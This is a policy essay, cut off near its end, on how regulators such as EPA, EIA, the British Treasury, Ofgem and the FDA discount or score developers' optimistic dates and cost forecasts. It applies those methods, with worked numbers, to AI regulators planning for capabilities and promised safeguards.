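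Some gas producers disputed this, saying that EPA's late rules, new paperwork and unstable credit prices had pushed them to sell to other buyers. EPA replied that their search for other buyers could itself be a sign that too few vehicles were using the gas. Both accounts may be partly right, and in either case EPA could not have foreseen the shortfall from a growth rate measured on past production.

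EPA now also estimates how much gas the existing vehicles can burn. It projects the number of vehicles from past registrations. It sets requirements for only two years at a time, partly to limit the damage from a wrong projection. The totals are 1.364 billion credits for 2026 and 1.424 billion for 2027.

Gas companies wanted EPA to allow for a new truck engine, the Cummins X15N, when it set the 2026 requirement. Industry forecasts put the engine's share of the truck market at 10 percent by 2030. One commenter calculated that if gas engines took even 3 percent of the market, demand would reach about 4.5 billion credits, more than three times the 2026 requirement. EPA declined to count the forecasts until it saw sustained orders, production and registrations. If truck buyers adopt the engine quickly, the requirement will be too low, and EPA can correct it in the next rule. A requirement three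 times too high would have been much harder to undo, because refiners would have been short of credits immediately.

### Ten percent for an untried reactor

The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) has to estimate what new kinds of power plants will cost before anyone has built one. Its model of the American energy system finds the cheapest way to supply electricity, so if the estimate for one of these plants is too low, the model projects that too many will be built. To prevent this, EIA multiplies the estimated cost of an unproven design by a technological optimism factor.

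EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) multiplies the base cost estimate for small nuclear reactors by a factor of 1.10, raising it from $8,937 to $9,831 per kilowatt of capacity, excluding interest during construction. The factor is 1.05 for large reactors and 1.10 for gas plants that capture 95 percent of their carbon dioxide, while solar and wind get no increase. EIA applies the factor to the first four units of a design and reduces it to 1.0 as companies gain experience. *Learning and Cost Reductions for Generating Technologies* (Gumerman and Marnay, 2004) describes how EIA's model worked at the time, when the factor fell from 1.10 to 1.0 in four equal steps.

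The 10 percent factor is hard to reconcile with its sources, which Gumerman and Marnay report were historical data and estimates by Ed Merrow at RAND. To match actual costs in Merrow's study of chemical and mineral plants, an official would have had to multiply the earliest estimates by about 2.0, third-stage estimates by 1.3, and the last estimates, made with detailed engineering complete, by 1.08. A factor of 1.10 is therefore about right for a design whose engineering is nearly finished, but far too low for an early design.

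EIA's base estimate already includes an allowance for unforeseen costs, so the full correction is larger than 10 percent. In 2002 this allowance was between 5 and 10 percent for almost every technology, but for conventional nuclear plants EIA used a multiplier of 2.19, which raised their cost from $3,527 to $7,723 a kilowatt. EIA thus added 119 percent to the cost of a kind of reactor that companies had been building for decades, but a total of 16 to 18 percent to the cost of fuel cells and solar thermal plants, which hardly anyone had built.

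EIA has an advantage over the fuel regulators because it starts from figures by Sargent & Lundy, an engineering consultancy, rather than a developer's sales price. A developer would probably have offered a lower number, as NuScale did when it told Congress about $5,000 a kilowatt for a project that later came to about $20,000. Still, doubling EIA's base estimate would raise it to almost $18,000, and EIA's published material on the factor doesn't show that 10 percent would cover the overruns on a first small reactor.

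A bigger weakness is that the model removes the factor according to how many units companies have built, whatever those units cost. If the first four small reactors cost twice their estimates, the factor would still drop to 1.0, and the model would take 9 percent off the price of the next one. The model also applies a learning rate, which cuts the cost of advanced nuclear components by 5 percent for each of the first three doublings of capacity. EPA, by contrast, lowers its percentiles when producers fall short.

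### Britain's standard uplifts

Since 2003, the British Treasury has published standard percentage corrections, called uplifts, that officials add to a project's estimated capital cost and construction time. It based them on the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald's review of 50 large public projects from the previous two decades.

| Type of project | Uplift to capital cost | Uplift to construction time |
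|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2–24% | 1–4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 4–51% | 2–39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3–44% | 1–20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6–66% | 3–25% |
| Equipment and development | 10–200% | 10–54% |

Officials begin with the higher figure, which applies to projects with a vague scope and poor control of risks. They reduce it as the project team shows that it has dealt with causes of overruns. The team should aim to reach the lower figure by the time it signs the main contract. Suppose engineers estimate that an unusual bridge will cost £100 million. Officials first add an uplift of 66 percent, which brings the allowance to £166 million. If the team then shows that it has dealt with the causes of half of past overruns, the uplift falls to 33 percent and the allowance to £133 million.

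The Treasury told departments to use their own records instead of these figures if they had good records. For departments that didn't, the 2022 edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging public spending, still gave the 2003 percentages, which came from projects mostly carried out in the 1980s and 1990s. The original 50 projects also covered a sixth category, outsourcing, so each category had about eight projects on average, and a single disaster could have greatly changed its uplift.

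The British figures would raise EIA's cost estimate for a small reactor by much more than a factor of 1.10 does. If the reactor counts as non-standard civil engineering, the 66 percent uplift raises $8,937 a kilowatt to about $14,800. If it counts as equipment and development, the cost triples to about $26,800. NuScale's last estimate falls between the two, although it included some financing costs that EIA's figure leaves out. The two results differ by about $12,000 a kilowatt, and an official can't determine from the table which category is right.

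The time uplifts are much smaller than the delays in cultivated meat or driverless cars. The largest, 54 percent, is equivalent to a delay ratio of about 1.5. The uplifts correct the construction time of projects that engineers already know how to build. A technology company's launch date also has to include the time needed to make the product work, so adding 54 percent to it would usually be too little.

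### Choosing how much risk to accept

A Treasury uplift gives officials one number for each stage of a project. Reference class forecasting, which the Department for Transport adopted for large schemes in 2004, gives them a spread of past results to choose from. Bent Flyvbjerg and the Danish consultancy COWI wrote the department's guidance on the method.

Officials pick a reference class, such as past rail projects, and rank the projects in it by the percentage each ran over its estimate at the time of the decision to build. Then they decide how much risk of overspending they will accept. If they accept a 50 percent risk, they add the median overrun to the new estimate. If they accept only a 20 percent risk, they add the overrun that four in five past projects stayed within.

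| Reference class | Past projects | Uplift for a 50% risk of overspending | For a 20% risk | For a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 68% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | 83% |

The right-hand column depends on very few cases. Only three or four of the 34 bridges and tunnels ran over by more than 83 percent, so one more large overrun could have raised that figure noticeably.

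The method got an early trial in Edinburgh, where promoters of a tram line estimated a base cost of £255 million and added about £64 million for contingencies. The engineering firm Arup reviewed the plan in 2004 and applied the 57 percent rail uplift:

£255 million × 1.57 = £400 million

The trams opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of £776 million, or about £630 million in 2004 prices. The comparison with the estimates is rough because the route had changed. The corrected estimate was much closer than the promoters' £320 million, but it was still more than £200 million too low. The overrun was well above those of nine in ten rail projects in the class. One such result does not refute the method, since a tenth of projects should exceed the 10 percent line, but it does show how little protection the correction gives on any single project.

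The researcher Jung Eun Park tested the British approach more broadly in 2021 and found that transport projects overran their budgets by much less after it came in. Some of that improvement is automatic. If railways estimated at £100 million have always cost £140 million, officials who add 40 percent will see the average overrun fall to zero, though the railways cost as much as before. This gives ministers a better idea of the bill, as a discount is meant to, but it removes only the bias. To find out whether estimating had improved, a researcher would have to compare the scatter of the errors before and after 2004. A generous budget may also push costs up, because contractors who know that it includes a 40 percent allowance have less reason to save money.

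The choice of risk level also depends on what the law allows. British ministers are allowed to choose the 20 percent column because they would rather set aside too much money than run out. EPA can't make that kind of choice when it cuts a fuel requirement, because the D.C. Circuit told it to aim for accuracy and not to lean deliberately in the direction it preferred.

### Data, change and inflated figures

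| Method | Data the agency needs | What makes the correction change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA's percentiles | Each year's projected range and actual output | New results every year | Few plants, and different ones each year |
| EIA's optimism factor | Past costs of first units | The number of units built | Ignores what those units cost |
| Treasury uplifts | Early estimates and final costs by type of project | Evidence that the team has reduced its risks | Old data and broad categories |
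| Reference class forecasting | The same for dozens of similar projects | New projects joining the class | Needs similar projects to exist |

All four methods require data from finished projects, which are scarcest for the newest technologies. For its 2019 projection, EPA had three years of results and had to use one company's failures to discount another's plans. EIA has no finished American small reactors to draw on, so it used a general figure from other industries. Reference class forecasting works best for roads because governments have built thousands of them, but roads are also where it is least needed.

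EPA had years of reliable data on gas production, but by 2024 the number of vehicles had become the limit, so more data would not have helped. Texas had a similar problem when speculators joined its queue and made the previous year's connection rates useless. An agency that relies on a historical rate has to know why past projects fell short and check that new ones would fall short for the same reason.

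The methods differ most in how easily a developer can defeat them. A railway promoter who knows the uplift can cancel it by submitting a lower estimate. Under the Treasury's method, promoters can also argue the uplift down by claiming to have managed their risks, and officials may not discover otherwise until construction starts. EPA's cap stops a fuel producer from claiming more than its plant could make, although the producer can still shift the projected opening date. EIA's method is the hardest to manipulate because its base estimate comes from an engineering consultancy, so a reactor company gains nothing by quoting a low price. This works only where someone other than the developer knows enough to make the estimate.

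## How regulators get developers to give better projections

EPA and the British Treasury correct developers' figures after receiving them, which gives developers little reason to send better ones. A company that knows the correction can also inflate its forecast to offset it. If an energy regulator cuts every cost forecast by 15 percent, a company that expects to spend £100 million can submit £118 million and get what it needs, while one that submits its real estimate gets £85 million.

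Developers can pad their projections without penalty, a problem known as cheap talk. Ohio responded by making data-centre developers pay for most of the power they requested, even if they used less. Other regulators have offered menus of rewards, imposed legal liability or attached conditions to permission. Forecasters score each other's predictions, and an AI regulator could score developers' projections in the same way.

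### Ofgem's menu

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, limits what the owners of gas pipes and power lines can charge. It sets each company's spending allowance several years ahead and depends on the companies for much of the evidence. Between 2005 and 2021 it used a scheme called the Information Quality Incentive, under which a company that submitted a high forecast got a larger allowance but kept a smaller share of any money it saved. The company also got a smaller upfront payment, or had to pay a charge.

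Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) gives the full matrix for transmission companies. In the part below, Ofgem's estimate of the cost is 100, and the allowance is three-quarters of that estimate plus a quarter of the company's.

| | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance | 100 | 102.5 | 105 | 107.5 |
| Company's share of savings or overspending | 50% | 47.5% | 45% | 42.5% |
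| Upfront payment | 2.50 | 1.19 | −0.25 | −1.81 |
| Total reward if it spends 100 | 2.50 | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| Total reward if it spends 110 | −2.50 | −2.38 | −2.50 | −2.88 |
| Total reward if it spends 120 | −7.50 | −7.13 | −7.00 | −7.13 |
| Total reward if it spends 130 | −12.50 | −11.88 | −11.50 | −11.38 |

The total reward is the upfront payment plus the company's share of the gap between its allowance and its spending. A company that expects to spend 110 can compare three forecasts:

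Forecast 100: 2.50 + 0.50 × (100 − 110) = −2.50

Forecast 110: 1.1875 + 0.475 × (102.5 − 110) = −2.375

Forecast 120: −0.25 + 0.45 × (105 − 110) = −2.50

(The table rounds 1.1875 to 1.19.) In every row, a company loses least by forecasting honestly. It still gains by cutting costs, because if it forecasts 110 and then spends 100, its reward rises from −2.38 to 2.38.

The matrix also imposed only a small penalty for inaccurate forecasts. Its entries all fit the rule that a company loses 0.00125 × d² if its forecast misses its spending by d points. Padding by 15 points therefore cost less than 0.3 percent of the budget. Ofgem tested stronger versions and calculated in its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) that even under those, a company that overstated its costs by 15 percent would lose only about 1 percent of its spending.

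Companies could gain far more by influencing Ofgem's own estimate. Suppose a company that expects to spend 100 submits 110, with evidence that leads Ofgem to raise its estimate to 110 as well. The company gets an allowance of 110, keeps half of the 10 it doesn't spend, and collects an upfront payment of 2.75, for a total reward of 7.75. It would have earned 2.50 by telling the truth.

In practice companies forecast more than they spent, in some groups by over 20 percent, though Ofgem accepted that part of the gap could be real savings. Ofgem also dropped the scheme because it was complicated, because companies that dislike losses may prefer a generous allowance even if it lowers their expected profit, and because it had seen no evidence that companies paid their staff for accurate forecasts. Some companies complained that Ofgem had not published the detailed design before they submitted their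 plans, so they could hardly have responded to it.

Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2019) describes the replacement Ofgem chose that May. A company keeps 50 percent of its savings on costs that Ofgem can check independently, for example against past spending or competitive bids, and 15 percent on the rest. If its costs are split evenly between the two kinds, it keeps 32.5 percent overall. Some companies objected that this weakens the reward for saving money where costs are most uncertain and managers could save the most.

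Ofgem also added direct rewards and penalties for the quality of a company's plan. Its first proposal put all forecasts more than 4 percent above Ofgem's own estimate in the same bottom category. One company pointed out that a firm already above that threshold would face no further penalty for inflating its forecast heavily. The final design charged companies 10 percent of the costs Ofgem judged poorly justified, so the penalty rose with the amount of those costs. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024) lists the results for eight companies. National Grid's electricity transmission business lost £64.1 million, five companies gained between £0.6 million and £21.8 million, and two neither gained nor lost.

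It isn't clear that companies now pad their requests less. Some companies asked Ofgem to bring the old menu back. Oxera (2025), a consultancy that has worked for network companies, reports that Ofgem allowed 85 percent of the baseline spending that companies requested in the latest round, compared with 84 percent in the round before. That share depends on how strict Ofgem was as well as how much companies padded.

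An AI regulator doesn't set developers' revenue, so it has no allowance to offer. It would also have a worse version of Ofgem's problem, since much of what it knows about future systems comes from the developers. But it could offer a menu for something it supplies itself, such as testing. Suppose an agency charges $1 million for a testing slot in a fixed month, which the developer loses if its model is late, and $1.2 million for a slot that it can move. A late developer with a fixed slot must pay another $1 million, so the fixed slot is cheaper on average only if the chance of being late is below 20 percent. The agency can then infer from the developer's choice how firm the date is, without making its own estimate. The amounts would have to be much larger for a company that spends billions, which might otherwise buy the movable slot even if it expected to be on time.

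### Liability for forecasts

AeroFarms and AppHarvest published their revenue projections when they agreed to merge with shell companies known as special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs). A 1995 American law protects many corporate forecasts from investors' lawsuits, but not those made in an initial public offering, the ordinary way of first selling shares to the public. Some people in the market believed that the law protected forecasts made in SPAC mergers.

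*A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* examines SPAC mergers from 2004 to 2021. About 80 percent of the firms gave projections, which looked four years ahead on average. Of those whose later revenue the researchers could observe, 35 percent met or beat their projections, and the proportion was lower for longer forecasts. If the projections had been honest median estimates, about half of the firms would have met or beaten them. The 35 percent may overstate the firms' accuracy, because it excludes any that collapsed before reporting revenue. Projected revenue growth was about three times the growth that comparable firms actually achieved.

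Bold forecasts still attracted buyers. In *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?*, Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar (2023) found that firms projecting faster growth had higher share returns and more trading by small investors in the five days around their merger announcements, but found little evidence that professional investors responded. The firms later fell well short of both their projections and their peers, according to the University at Buffalo (2022), where Dambra teaches.

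In January 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission removed the protection for SPACs that use projections to market a merger (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Adopts Final Rules to Align SPACs More Closely with IPOs*, 2024). It also made the company being bought legally responsible for the merger's registration document (Cooley PubCo, 2024).

The economist Yuchi Yao argues that the change may cost more than it saves. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (2026) describes Yao's simulation, in which the rule prevents $5.75 billion of losses for less sophisticated investors by blocking a small number of weak mergers. It also lowers the value of private firms by $9.80 billion, because many of them lose a way to raise money. Both figures come from a model and have not been observed. Yao reasons that professional investors can test a detailed plan and learn from it, so they lose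 information when companies stop publishing one. For example, the Swedish car maker Polestar gave target launch years for three future models in its 2021 merger. Two of the dates were too optimistic, but investors could at least question them.

Companies facing liability can stop giving forecasts. Yao notes that firms making ordinary public offerings are already cautious about detailed forecasts because they fear lawsuits. University of Michigan's *U-M research tempers optimistic projections for special purpose acquisition companies, or SPACs* reports that firms made fewer projections, and over shorter periods, after merging with SPACs. Liability may not be the reason, since the firms had already raised their money by then.

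Anthropic is planning an initial public offering, and the 1995 protection doesn't cover forecasts the company makes in it. A regulator could usefully borrow liability for misleading statements from securities law. A company's internal schedules could then be evidence that it had misled officials about when a safeguard would be ready.

It would be a mistake to penalize companies just because their projected dates turn out wrong. Investors mainly need protection from overly optimistic promises, but an AI regulator also needs early warnings of danger. If wrong dates created liability, a company that predicted a dangerous capability two years too early would be liable, while a company that gave no warning would not. Lawyers would then delete dates from warnings or hedge them with "as soon as". Yao instead proposes requiring companies to disclose their main assumptions and what would happen if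 things went badly. An AI regulator could ask for the same disclosures without making companies liable for honest errors.

### Permission that depends on progress

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often has to rely on a company's promise of later evidence. Its accelerated approval pathway lets it approve a drug for a serious condition because the drug improves an early sign, such as the time before a cancer grows, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better. It can sell the drug in the meantime, so it may lose little if the trial is late.

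*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that in 2022 the health department's inspector general found 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of these trials were past their original completion dates. Four were more than five years late, according to CenterWatch's *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say*. Public health insurance programmes spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs with overdue trials.

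The count of 35 out of 104 trials leaves out finished trials, and some of the other 69 could still miss their dates, so 34 percent is not the share of trials that run late.

Requiring complete evidence before any sale would also deny patients the benefits of early access. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each.

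Late in 2022 Congress changed the law after a dispute over Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA had approved despite weak evidence that it helped patients. The FDA can now withdraw a drug faster, and companies must report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year. The FDA can also require a trial to be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards. AgencyIQ's *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* notes that the agency had already done this with some companies, but without explicit authority. Starting early also helps the trial, because patients have less reason to enrol once they can get the drug from their doctors.

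The agency then had to define "under way". In a draft, FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway*, it took up that question. Kaltenboeck and colleagues list the three tests it uses:

- The target completion date fits a trial that the company runs diligently.
- There is evidence of progress towards that date.
- Patients have started to enrol.

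The diligence test matters because a company that faces a penalty for lateness has a reason to ask for a later date. The FDA can judge such a request against the many trials it has seen. As of May 2026, the agency had still not finalized its general guidance on the pathway (Clinical Leader, 2026).

Conditional approval fits a safety timeline better than the other remedies do. Suppose a developer wants to release a model in March and promises a stronger filter against biological misuse by September. An agency with power over the release could first ask for a working version of the filter, named staff and an agreed test, then set a date for withdrawing the model if the filter did not arrive. Anthropic had its filters ready for Claude Opus 4 when its own policy required them, but it loosened part of that policy just before the launch. A developer would probably find it harder to change a condition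 set by a regulator.

Several parts of the drug rules would not carry over to AI. The agency could enforce a deadline only if it had the legal power to refuse or withdraw permission. A report every 180 days would be too infrequent for a company that releases a new model every four months. Withdrawal works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded, so the safeguard for those models would have to be finished before release. Officials can measure a drug trial's progress by counting patients, such as 300 enrolled out of 600. Research into what happens inside a model has no such count, so an agency that made permission depend on that research would end up arguing about whether it was on schedule.

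### Scoring dated probabilities

Since 1950, forecasters who predict rain as a probability have used a score proposed by the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The score is (q − o)², where q is the probability they gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a 70 percent chance scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they really believe. Suppose a developer believes there is a 70 percent chance that its system will pass a certain test by the end of 2027. Its expected score depends on what it tells the regulator:

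If it says 70 percent: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

If it says 90 percent: 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

If it says 50 percent: 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.25

The Brier score penalizes overstatement and understatement equally, because misreporting raises the expected penalty by the square of the difference between the stated and the believed probability. Many plausible scores lack this property. If the agency used the distance between the stated probability q and the outcome, a developer that believed 70 percent would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the score would reward exaggeration. Ofgem's matrix also charged companies for the square of their error, so the menu was in effect a scoring rule paid in pounds.

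An agency could ask each developer to file probabilities that defined events will happen by each of several dates. For example, a developer might put the chance of its system passing the test at 10 percent by June 2027, 40 percent by December 2027 and 70 percent by December 2028. If the system passed in October 2027, the three scores, measured as squared errors, would be 0.01, 0.36 and 0.09. An early first date would give the agency its first score within months.

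The case for keeping the filings confidential is that developers can also use a public date as a target or a sales claim, aimed at staff, investors or rivals. A private filing doesn't reach those audiences, and officials can compare it with the developer's public claims. The developer still has a motive to skew the filing, because it wants something from the agency.

That motive can outweigh the score's incentive to report honestly. Suppose each percentage point of stated probability that a dangerous capability will arrive costs the developer $100,000 in extra testing and delay, and the agency charges $10 million multiplied by the Brier score. A developer that believes the chance is 70 percent would do best by filing 20 percent. Its expected charge would rise from $2.1 million to $4.6 million, but its testing and delay costs would fall from $7 million to $2 million. If the charge were ten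 times as large, it would file 65 percent. The agency must therefore set a large charge or limit how far it acts on any one developer's number.

Regulators also need many forecasts to score a developer reliably. If a developer called 20 independent events 90 percent likely and only 14 happened, the agency would have good evidence of exaggeration, because an honest and accurate forecaster would get a result that bad only about once in 90 tries. But most AI capability forecasts depend on the same general pace of progress, so twenty misses may be little more evidence than one or two. Short-term questions on different subjects help, such as the number of operations in the next training run, the month when a security project will finish, and the score on a particular test.

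Unlike weather forecasters, developers can influence what they forecast. A company that filed a low probability of passing a test by a deadline could make its forecast look accurate by postponing the test. OpenAI defined its own "research intern" and judged whether it had succeeded, and a scoring scheme would be worthless if developers could do that. The agency would have to write the questions and run the tests, or at least audit them.

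Unanswered questions are easier to deal with under scoring than under liability. The agency can treat a blank answer as a forecast of 50 percent, which always scores 0.25. A developer that believes the probability is p expects to score p × (1 − p) if it answers honestly. That is never more than 0.25, and lower scores are better, so on average the developer gains nothing by leaving the question blank.

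If investors could obtain the forecasts that developers file with the agency and sue over them, developers would let their lawyers choose the numbers. The agency would therefore need a law protecting honest forecasts in confidential filings, but not figures that a company knew to be false. Confidentiality would prevent outsiders from checking the agency's work while the forecasts were pending. The agency could partly address this by publishing each probability and its score after the forecast date had passed.

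## How an AI regulator can weigh a developer's date or cost

No AI regulator yet scores developers' probabilities of reaching a milestone by a given date, but European officials already receive some of the forecasts they would need to do so. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each serious risk, such as help with cyberattacks, signatories define tiers of measurable ability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They then estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range or a probability distribution and can draw on forecasts made with other developers, but they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

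Signatories to the Code must review their frameworks at least every 12 months and log every change, and the EU's AI Office gets unredacted copies within five business days. The Office could therefore keep a record of each developer's dates. A developer that misses a date has probably not broken the Code, because the Code has officials treat information about future developments as "subject to change". When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must account for how accurate similar past assessments were, so an official has grounds to ask how earlier estimates turned out.

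The public sees less than the AI Office does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of what it does under the Code, describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control but gives no date for reaching any tier. The version OpenAI files with the AI Office may include dates.

The office may not have the staff to use them. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting wrote that it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They asked for a foresight unit and an AI safety team of 100. A signatory can also withdraw from the Code at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

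American state laws do not require dates. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This ban could cover a safeguard date that a company knew to be false, while protecting an honest date that turned out wrong.

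New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same framework language and the same quarterly summaries, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It also lets a new state office add reporting requirements, so New York could probably ask for dates without another vote. The office is tiny, though, and its first full-time hire came in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

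In June 2026 a federal executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Early access lets officials test a model that already exists, with a month's notice at most. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether developers also share forecasts.

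Neither the Code nor the state laws require developers to say when a promised safeguard will be ready. Under the Code, a developer's report on a new model does include a general description of the safeguards planned for future versions.

### Sorting the claim

Suppose a developer files an estimate with a regulator that its models will pass the next tier for cyberattacks in 24 months. (The filing and its figures are invented.) Before correcting the date, an official needs to know what event it refers to and who will judge whether it has happened. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies following the Code, includes a tier that an outsider could test. A model reaches it by solving, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. OpenAI's highest cyber tier is more open to dispute because it includes finding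 and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems".

The official also has to ask whether the date is a forecast or a target, and whether it depends on conditions such as a new data centre opening on time. If the developer projects 24 months assuming the data centre opens on time, and the chance of that is 60 percent, the chance of meeting the date can't be much above 60 percent, however good the forecast is. A developer that follows METR's template answers part of this in advance by giving its assumptions and its 10th, 50th and 90th percentile estimates, whereas a single number could be any of the three.

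The next step is to choose a reference class. The closest is the developer's own record on the same kind of claim, followed by the records of other AI developers. Cultivated meat and hydrogen are poor matches for a capability date, because their delay ratios measured when a product went on sale or a plant opened, while a capability date concerns what a system can do in a test. The few AI capability dates that came due inside the developers' own companies had ratios between about 0.6 and 1.2. An official who also considers Elon Musk's dates, which are mostly still unmet, might reasonably assume a median ratio of 1.25.

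The spread of delay ratios matters as much as the median, and the evidence for it is worse. For convenience, an official can assume that the ratios are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, so that taking twice the median time is as likely as taking half of it. Sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithms, measures the spread. With a sigma of 0.5, eight outcomes in ten fall between 0.53 and 1.9 times the median. The six dated safety goals that Anthropic had finished by October give a sigma of about 0.6, but it drops below 0.2 without the one very late goal. An official should therefore try several values of sigma.

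### The date to be ready

Suppose that every month an agency is unprepared after the capability arrives costs the public L, and every month that testers and computers sit idle before it arrives costs C. The agency plans to be ready by a certain month and wonders whether to wait one month longer. If the capability has not arrived by then, waiting saves C. If it has, waiting costs L. Call the probability that it has arrived F. Waiting pays as long as C × (1 − F) is greater than L × F, and the two are equal when:

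F = C ÷ (C + L)

The agency should be ready by the date by which the event has that probability of happening. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many will sell.

If being unprepared is nine times as costly as being idle, F is 1 ÷ 10, so the agency needs the 10th percentile of possible arrival dates. One-tenth of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below its middle, which gives:

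Median arrival: 24 × 1.25 = 30 months

Date to be ready: 30 × e^(−1.28 × 0.5) = 16 months

The developer's date is probably optimistic, but the agency should still be ready eight months before it. If hiring and building secure computers takes a year, that work has to start in month 4.

| Assumption changed | Median arrival (months) | Date to be ready (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 16 |
| Median delay ratio of 1 | 24 | 13 |
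| Median delay ratio of 2 | 48 | 25 |
| Sigma of 0.25 | 30 | 22 |
| Sigma of 1 | 30 | 8 |
| L = C | 30 | 30 |
| L = 3C | 30 | 21 |
| L = 99C | 30 | 9 |

With this spread and these costs, the agency should plan to be ready after the developer's date only if developers usually take more than 1.9 times as long as they project. A wider spread makes the agency's best date earlier, so knowing less about a developer's accuracy is a reason to prepare sooner.

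An agency can prepare in stages. Drafting a rule and agreeing on a test method cost little, so L might be 99 times C for that work, and the agency should finish it by month 9. Secure computers are expensive to leave idle, so L might be only 3 times C for them, and they can wait until month 21.

An agency should publish its readiness date, which is a decision, separately from its forecast. If an AI regulator announced a 16-month readiness date as its forecast, it would invite the complaint that the D.C. Circuit upheld against EPA's fuel projections. It can instead say that it expects the capability in about 30 months and wants its testers in place by month 16 in case the capability arrives early.

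Anthropic made a similar choice with Claude Opus 4, adding stronger protections before it knew whether they were necessary. It said it wanted to be prepared before they were required, and that it expected to need time to refine them.

### A promised safeguard

For a safeguard, the dangerous error is expecting it too early, so the rule is reversed. Suppose the same developer promises a filter against the new hacking ability, also in 24 months, and the agency must choose a month from which it will let the public rely on it. Let L be the harm from each month of exposure if the filter is late, and C the loss from each month of unnecessary waiting if it is early. The best month is the one by which the filter has a probability of L ÷ (C + L) of being ready, which is 90 percent when L = 9C.

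Assume the same spread but a median delay ratio of 2, because safety research often loses out to products inside a company:

Median arrival: 24 × 2 = 48 months

90 percent confidence: 48 × e^(1.28 × 0.5) = 91 months

After adjustment, the company's 24-month projection for the capability becomes 16 months, and its 24-month projection for the filter becomes more than seven and a half years. The filter figure depends heavily on assumptions that have little evidence behind them. It would be 46 months with a ratio of 1, which is roughly what Anthropic achieved on its own short-term goals, and 66 months with a ratio of 2 and a sigma of 0.25. Under the original assumptions, the filter has about an 8 percent chance of being ready on time. If the errors in the two dates are independent, there is about a 75 percent chance that the capability arrives before the filter.

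The agency should not write "month 91" into a permit, because a date that far off means the promise is too uncertain to plan around. It would do better to make release depend on a working filter. If that isn't possible, it can shorten the exposure by requiring a cruder safeguard that exists today, such as limiting the model to customers whose identity the developer has checked.

### Costs and electricity

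The same rule works for a quantity. Suppose a data-centre developer asks for 100 megawatts, past projects used a median of 50 percent of their requests with a sigma of 0.3, and each megawatt of shortage costs three times as much as an idle one. The grid operator should build for the 75th percentile, which is about 61 megawatts. If a contract made the developer pay 85 percent of the cost of idle capacity, an idle megawatt would cost the public much less, and the operator should build about 82 megawatts, provided the median use stayed at 50 percent.

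Compliance costs don't carry the risk of acting too early or too late. An official has to compare a rule's total cost with its total benefit, so the right figure is the average of the possible costs, and a cautious percentile would bias the comparison. Nobody has good evidence of how much AI developers overstate these costs, but the official can work out how large the overstatement would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a developer projects that a testing rule would cost it $10 million a year, and the agency values the benefit at $7 million. The rule is worthwhile only if the true cost is below 70 percent of the projection. Firms have overstated costs by that much in the past, so it is worth paying an engineer to check the figure. If the benefit were $2 million, the rule would be worthwhile only if the developer had overstated the cost more than fivefold, and the agency could drop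 the rule without determining how biased the projection is.

### Discount heavily, trust the date or wait for a trigger

Some people would discount any date from a company with something to sell, and the record in other industries supports them, since dates there often slipped by a factor of about 3. Others would trust AI developers on capabilities, because the developers see unreleased models and outside forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress. The table compares these positions for the 24-month projection, assuming a true median of 30 months, a sigma of 0.5 and L = 9C.

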